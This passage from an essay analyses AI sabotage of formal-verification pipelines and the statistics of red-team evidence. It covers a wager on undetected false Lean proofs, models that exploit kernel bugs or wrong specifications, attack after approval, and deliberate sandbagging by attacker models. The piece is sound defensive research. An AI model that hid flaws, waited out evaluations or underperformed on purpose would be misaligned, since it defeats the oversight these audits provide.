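Trusted people could write the specification first, as Rute proposed for open problems. This is realistic when the requirement is short and stable, for example that decompressing a file must return the original data. For a new system, writing the specification may be a large part of the work people hoped to give the model.

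Few specifications will attract dozens of volunteers within a day. Reviewers' time is scarce even for mathematics that people want to use. Mathlib has around 3,000 open contributions, more than 600 of them active in the review queue, and does not currently accept AI reviews.

### A wager on a false proof

In September 2026 two formal-methods specialists used the forum LessWrong to announce a bet about whether a false proof could survive this kind of attention. Max, who has about eight years' experience in formal methods, bets that one will within a year. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, bets against it. Max wins if somebody publishes a flawed, AI-generated Lean proof that meets three conditions:

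- The proof passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining it and discuss it on the Lean community's chat server.
- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover the flaw, which may be a subtly wrong statement or an exploit of Lean itself.

The loser will give $256 to a charity the winner chooses. The stake is too small to show much about how confident either of them is.

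Max and Thomas both expect more soundness bugs in Lean, and both expect some AI models to exploit them. Max's main argument is that AI companies have strong financial incentives to train models on Lean proofs, and he thinks reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. He also draws on his work in computer security, where attackers have succeeded in ways defenders never considered, such as exploiting the physics of a memory chip. Programmers hold contests to write code that people cannot understand, so he doubts experts will notice every well-hidden trick.

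Thomas, who tested the malformed Collatz definition, relies on experts being able to inspect a proof in many ways. They can load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and examine every part without running the author's code. Tampering with how Lean reads a file requires distinctive commands, which a text search may be enough to find. He also thinks Lean has a limited number of places to hide an exploit, and that the community collectively understands them. He worries most about volume, since a model can write 100 million lines and put a small exploit anywhere in them. He admits that his analysis includes little about attacks through the theorem statement.

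That admission is the best reason to take Max's side. Thomas's case is strong for exploits of the kernel, because experts can automate many of his inspections and apply them to every definition in a large library. But these inspections wouldn't help much to catch a plausible but slightly wrong definition in a new theorem, and comparator would accept the theorem if the trusted file contained the same definition. Max seems more likely to win with a result like one of OpenAI's 300, on a specialised question with few expert readers, than with another famous conjecture.

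At the end of November 2026, the bet still appeared to be open, with about ten months left. The Riemann proof has passed comparator and received far more expert attention than the bet requires, over more than 48 hours. Nobody appears to have reported a flaw in it, but if somebody found one before the deadline, Max would have a strong claim to the money.

A win for Thomas would be hard to interpret, because he wins if experts quickly expose every false proof, if no model publishes one, or if a false proof is so good that nobody ever finds the flaw. Evaluators could get a clearer answer by planting a flaw. They could take a private copy of the Fermat library, delete a difficult part of the proof, and fill the gap with an exploit for a kernel bug that Lean's developers have since fixed. They would then give experts either this version or the genuine one, along with the unpatched kernel, and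 time how long the experts took to decide which they had.

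## What detection and sabotage rates can bound

An experiment with planted flaws produces counts, such as 40 of 50 flaws caught, or no successful attacks in 300 attempts. Evaluators want to use these counts to predict how often sabotage would succeed in a deployed pipeline. Running more attempts reduces the uncertainty due to chance but can't remove the rest, which comes from differences between the red team and a real attacker.

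### When every attack fails

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300 this is 4.9%, so if the true rate were above 1%, 300 failures in a row would be quite surprising. Statisticians usually rule out every value of p for which the chance is below 5%. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound:

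1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The approximation is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same bound to tests of AI models.

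| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Expected successes in 10,000 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 487 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 |

At a success rate of 1%, 10,000 attacks would produce about 100 successes, and the chance of none is practically zero. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is 63%. To be 95% sure of stopping all 10,000 attacks, defenders would need to hold the success rate to about 5 in a million, and evaluators would need about 584,000 attempts without a success to demonstrate it. These rates are per attack, not per delivery. If the model attacks in only one delivery out of 100, then 10,000 deliveries contain 100 attacks, and a 1% success rate gives a 63% chance of at least one success.

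Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied the same problem for software in aircraft and nuclear plants. Aviation rules require less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. This strict limit is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But if assessors start with no relevant knowledge, a period without failures gives only an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be failure-free. Establishing even that chance for a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

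The same reasoning applies to attacks. If evaluators initially consider every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, and n attacks have all failed, the probability that the next m will all fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 failed attacks, there is a 50% chance that the next 300 will all fail, but only a 2.9% chance that the next 10,000 will.

Evaluators who already have good reason to trust the pipeline can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of their confidence then comes from that earlier trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the software has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. Given the prior beliefs in that example, the assessor must have put the chance at 46% before the test.

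Upper bounds can also mislead decision-makers, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out. Suppose one pipeline stopped all 60 attacks and another let through 60 out of 3,000. The upper bounds on their failure rates are 4.9% and about 2.5%, so a manager who compared them would choose the pipeline with 60 known failures. It would be better to test the first pipeline more.

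Adding separate upper bounds on risk gives a total that is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises this problem for medical risks, and it applies equally to a pipeline with several stages. Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts at each of four stages and all 1,200 fail. The 95% upper bound on the success rate at each stage is about 1%, so adding the four bounds gives a 4% limit on the chance that an attacker who tries all four stages gets through at least one. But if the four rates added up to 4%, the chance of all 1,200 attempts failing would be far below 5%, so the data support a tighter bound of about 1% on the sum.

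The count of failed attempts has to start again after each repair. If the red team's 200th attempt succeeds and the developers fix the hole, the first 199 attempts tested an older pipeline, and the fix may have opened a new hole. Repairs also bring diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. The faults that caused the most failures tended to show up first, so each later repair achieved less. Repeated red-teaming probably has diminishing returns too, because developers first fix the holes that red teams find most easily.

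### When auditors catch 40 of 50

If auditors catch 40 of 50 planted flaws, the exact 95% interval for their detection rate is about 66% to 90%. If the true rate were 66%, they would catch 40 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 90%, they would catch 40 or fewer about as rarely. The auditors might therefore miss anywhere from one flaw in ten to one in three. If they catch 400 of 500, the interval narrows to about 76% to 83%.

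Small red-team tests leave even wider intervals. If 6 of 20 attacks succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Comparing two defences takes even more data. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 attempts against each defence to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

### Ten attempts at the same task

All these figures assume independent attempts. Attempts at the same task usually resemble each other, because a task with an unusual weakness is vulnerable every time. The standard correction divides the number of attempts by the *design effect*,

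1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With 50 tasks, 10 attempts at each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 500 attempts are worth about 91 independent ones. More attempts at the same 50 tasks would hardly help. Even with a million attempts per task, the total would never be worth more than 100 independent ones. New tasks help much more.

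Kaur cautions that the corrected number is only an approximation and should not go into the exact formula for a bound. A better method is to model the variation between tasks directly, for example with a beta-binomial distribution, which lets each task have its own success rate. If all 500 attempts fail, the choice of method makes a large difference:

| How evaluators treat the 500 failed attempts | 95% upper bound |
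|---|---|
| As 500 independent attempts | 0.6% |
| With a beta-binomial model and a correlation of 0.5 | 2.0% |
| As 91 independent attempts | 3.2% |
| As 50 independent tasks | 5.8% |

When every attempt fails, evaluators can't estimate the correlation from the results. They have to estimate it from another experiment, perhaps one with weaker defences, or use the last row. The same caution applies to Clover's perfect score on 240 incorrect programs, because they were four versions each of 60 programs.

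Published results often leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and for four of the prompts the model produced a response that they judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for prompts. But users receive responses, and the card doesn't show how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

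An adaptive attacker makes the difference even larger. If a red team submits a flawed specification, reads the rejection, revises the flaw and tries again 100 times, Kaur would count this as one trial, because each attempt depends on the one before. For a second trial, another person, or a model with no memory of the first, must start afresh. If 30 such trials all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 9.5% per trial, even if they included 3,000 submissions.

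### Estimating how many flaws remain

*Error seeding* uses planted flaws to estimate how many unplanted ones the auditors have missed. Suppose they find 40 of 50 planted flaws and also 8 that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the 8 are about 80% of the unplanted flaws, so about 10 exist and 2 remain. Using the 66% and 90% from the interval above gives between one and four remaining flaws. Chance also affects how many unplanted flaws the auditors found, so the true range is wider.

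The assumption of equal difficulty can fail badly even without an attacker. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets containing planted bugs, using more than 83 years of processor time. Three of the targets, a database, a packet analyser and a file identifier, also contained at least 50 real bugs that people had already reported. The fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs in these three targets (76%) and none of the 50 real ones. An estimate based on error seeding would have been zero real bugs.

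The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fuzzers. Most of the real bugs show up only with a memory-checking tool on, and those in the packet analyser needed command-line options that the experiment did not use. But the planted bugs were also in easier places. About 85% of them were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. The tool that planted them follows a known path through the program, so it cannot put bugs in code far from that path.

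If auditors catch planted flaws at rate d and unplanted ones at rate u, their estimate of the total number of unplanted flaws is too low by a factor of d/u. A saboteur tries to make u as small as possible. Suppose a project contains 10 honest mistakes, of which auditors catch 80%, and 20 deliberate flaws, of which they catch 5%. They will find about nine flaws, estimate a total of 11, and conclude that two or three remain, when 21 actually do. They could not detect this error from the counts, because they would still catch 80% of the planted flaws.

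The estimate is conservative if the planted flaws are at least as hard to find as the others. A good red team can probably achieve this for honest mistakes. For sabotage, evaluators would have to know that their red team hides flaws at least as well as the saboteur does, which they cannot learn from error seeding.

### Which attacker and which tasks

Every rate in a red-team test is for a particular attack policy and set of tasks. If s(a, t) is the probability that attack policy a succeeds on task t, the experiment estimates the average of s(a, t) over the tested tasks for the policy the red team used. Defenders need the average for the best policy available to the attacker, which is at least as high as the average for any policy the red team has tried.

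Successful test attacks therefore give a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate. After 6 successes in 20 attempts, evaluators can be fairly confident that this rate is at least 12% on similar tasks. But 30,000 failures do not give an upper bound, because they may all come from a policy that never tries an attack that would work. Evaluators could estimate the average success rate across attackers if they could sample at random from the policies that real attackers will use, but nobody has such a population to sample from, and a saboteur may invent a new policy after the test.

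Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of execution. Such a fault hardly matters to ordinary users, who would trigger it only by chance, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every day.

The test tasks need the same care. Kaur shows with a simple construction that a test with no successful sabotage, however large, places no limit on harm in deployment unless some assumption connects the two. All the harm might occur in a type of case that is almost absent from the test but very common in deployment. For example, a red team might fail to sabotage any of 30,000 specifications for sequential programs. If the customer then orders concurrent software, a specification can omit what happens when two processes write to the same file. Drawing test tasks at random from the customer's real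 work would largely solve this problem, as long as that work does not change.

Kaur defends clean results against critics who consider them almost worthless. In one calculation, evaluators run 520 tests to learn whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. Finding no harmful outputs is about 1.4 times as strong as evidence for the lower rate as finding a single one is for either rate. This is correct for ordinary use, where one failure in 520 is compatible with a low rate. A sabotage test is different because the attacker can reuse what works. A false proof that passes every checker will normally pass again, so an attacker who has one will succeed nearly 100% of the time until somebody fixes the fault.

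### Attackers that wait or hold back

A model can also behave well throughout the test and attack afterwards. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm this permits. If an adversary's behaviour is indistinguishable from an honest system's until the evaluators approve it, they will approve it as often as they approve honest systems. Suppose approval allows H further uses without inspection, and evaluators approve honest systems with probability at least 1 − γ. If harm occurs at rate v under attack and at rate p otherwise, the expected extra harm is at least

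H(v − p)(1 − γ).

For example, if approval covers 1,000 modules, attacks succeed 30% of the time, honest modules fail 1% of the time, and evaluators approve 95% of honest systems, the expected number of extra failures is at least 275. A stricter test reduces this number only if it also rejects more honest systems.

In Singh's experiments, the adversary was a separate program or model that tampered with an AI agent's inputs, not a scheming agent. When the attack was switched on after approval, agents in a simulated bank violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks, compared with none of 191 when it stayed off. In another experiment, a language model controlled the attack but was not told when approval happened, receiving only a hint before each task that was right 80% of the time. Its average estimate of the probability that approval had already happened was 7% before approval and 74% after.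 Keeping the end of the evaluation secret may therefore not be enough to prevent an attacker from detecting it.

Singh recommends continuing to monitor the system and withdrawing approval if too many violations occur. In live trials this cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per run of 24 tasks, although part of the reduction came from stopping early, after about 12 tasks on average. The method needs a trusted record of each violation. When an unfaithful specification passes every check, nobody records a violation, so a verification pipeline would need continuing audits of randomly chosen modules. These would draw on the same audit budget as the 20 reviews for 1,000 modules.

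The model that plays the attacker may also underperform in the test, either because it is too weak to find an attack that a later model would find or because it finds one and withholds it. Refusals, like those of Philipp's agents, are visible, but a deliberately weak attack looks the same as a strong defence.

Kaur recommends telling the two apart with a *positive control*, a test on a case where the right result is known, such as an old kernel with a known soundness bug. Let q₁ be the probability that a red-team campaign succeeds when there is a hole of this kind, and q₀ the probability that it seems to succeed when there is none. One failed campaign multiplies the odds that the real pipeline has such a hole by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

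If q₁ is 90%, the odds fall by a factor of nine when q₀ is 10%, but by a factor of only 1.5 when q₀ is 85%, so a high success rate against the known hole is not enough. In formal verification, a machine can confirm each claimed success, which should keep q₀ close to zero and make the odds fall by a factor of about ten.

That calculation assumes the model tries as hard on the real pipeline as on the control. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it will deliberately find nothing on the real pipeline. If the pipeline has a hole, every campaign will then fail with probability at least 20%, so no number of failed campaigns can reduce the odds of a hole by more than a factor of five. Kaur makes a similar argument about a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested. Campaigns by people and by unrelated models would help, because they are less likely to hold back for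 the same reason. The known hole must also look like part of an ordinary pipeline, or the model can show its full ability only on the control.

### Flaws that nobody recognises

Evaluators score some working flaws as failed attacks, which makes the measured sabotage success rate too low. For example, if the model's specification for a drug pump and the reference specification both omit power cuts, no counterexample will show that the omission is a working flaw.

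If one reference specification in 100 has a gap that an attacker could use, 30,000 failed attempts do not justify a claim of 1 in 10,000. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a follow-up paper by Littlewood and Strigini (2011), observes that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and about how results are judged correct then matter more than the length of the test. A second reference specification by an independent team would expose some gaps, though both teams can overlook the same event, such as a power cut, much as two kernels can share a bug.

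### Ruling out attacks without sampling them

The best reply to these limits is that engineers do not need to sample attacks they can rule out. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft computers, proposes building systems whose reliability does not directly depend on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. In a verification pipeline, the auditors' detection rate against an unknown attacker is such a quantity.

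Philipp's verified proof checker rejected all five bogus proofs in the red-team test. Five rejections alone give an upper bound of 45% on the rate at which it accepts bogus proofs, which is too high to be useful. But a proof also shows that the checker never accepts a false claim, whatever bogus proof someone submits. If comparator also checks that the submitted proof matches a vetted statement, the model cannot pass by proving an easier theorem instead. Neither argument depends on the red team's skill.

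Both arguments have assumptions, for example that the compiler works and that the vetted statement means what people think it means. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to include such assumptions in a risk estimate, which is to treat the system as failing whenever one of them is false. The probability of successful sabotage is then at most

P(an assumption is false) + P(an attack succeeds by a route the argument does not cover).

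The first term behaves differently from a success rate. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, 10,000 attacks will almost certainly produce a success. If there is a 1% chance that the checker has a soundness bug, there is a 99% chance that it has none and all 10,000 attacks on it fail. The chance of a bug stays at 1% however often people use the checker. The 2011 follow-up calls this kind of evidence "probability of perfection" and argues that good practice and proofs support it better than they support any particular failure rate.

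*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how a system's architecture can determine a simple formula for its risk. Suppose one checker wrongly accepts 1% of bogus proofs, and there is a 1% chance that a second checker is imperfect. If the first checker's mistakes are independent of whether the second is imperfect, both accept a given bogus proof with probability at most 0.01%. An attacker who can practise against the first checker will submit only bogus proofs that it accepts, which raises its error rate from 1% to 100%. The bound then rises to 1%, the chance that the second checker is imperfect.

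This doubt is hard to quantify. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Their 1993 paper gives a formula for judging a method by its record. If all n previous projects succeeded and assessors had no opinion beforehand, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten verified checkers with no known soundness bugs, the probability that the eleventh has one would be 1 in 12, or about 8%. It would be higher if some of the ten had undiscovered bugs.

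In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to make errors in proofs much rarer, but they still expected a gap between a formal description and the real product. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no problem where proofs had already done so. A proof checker is now a strong candidate because its requirement is short and its input is a file, while a drug pump is a poor candidate because it has a long specification and physical parts.

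The structural argument is therefore convincing for proofs, but it leaves most of the risk unaddressed when the model also writes the specification. Suppose engineers estimate a 2% chance that the checker or its compiler is flawed, and 300 test attacks on specifications have all failed. Over 100 real attacks, the checker adds at most 2% to the risk. For attacks on specifications, the upper bound is 1% per attack, so the chance of at least one success could be as high as 63%, assuming real attackers are no better than the red team.
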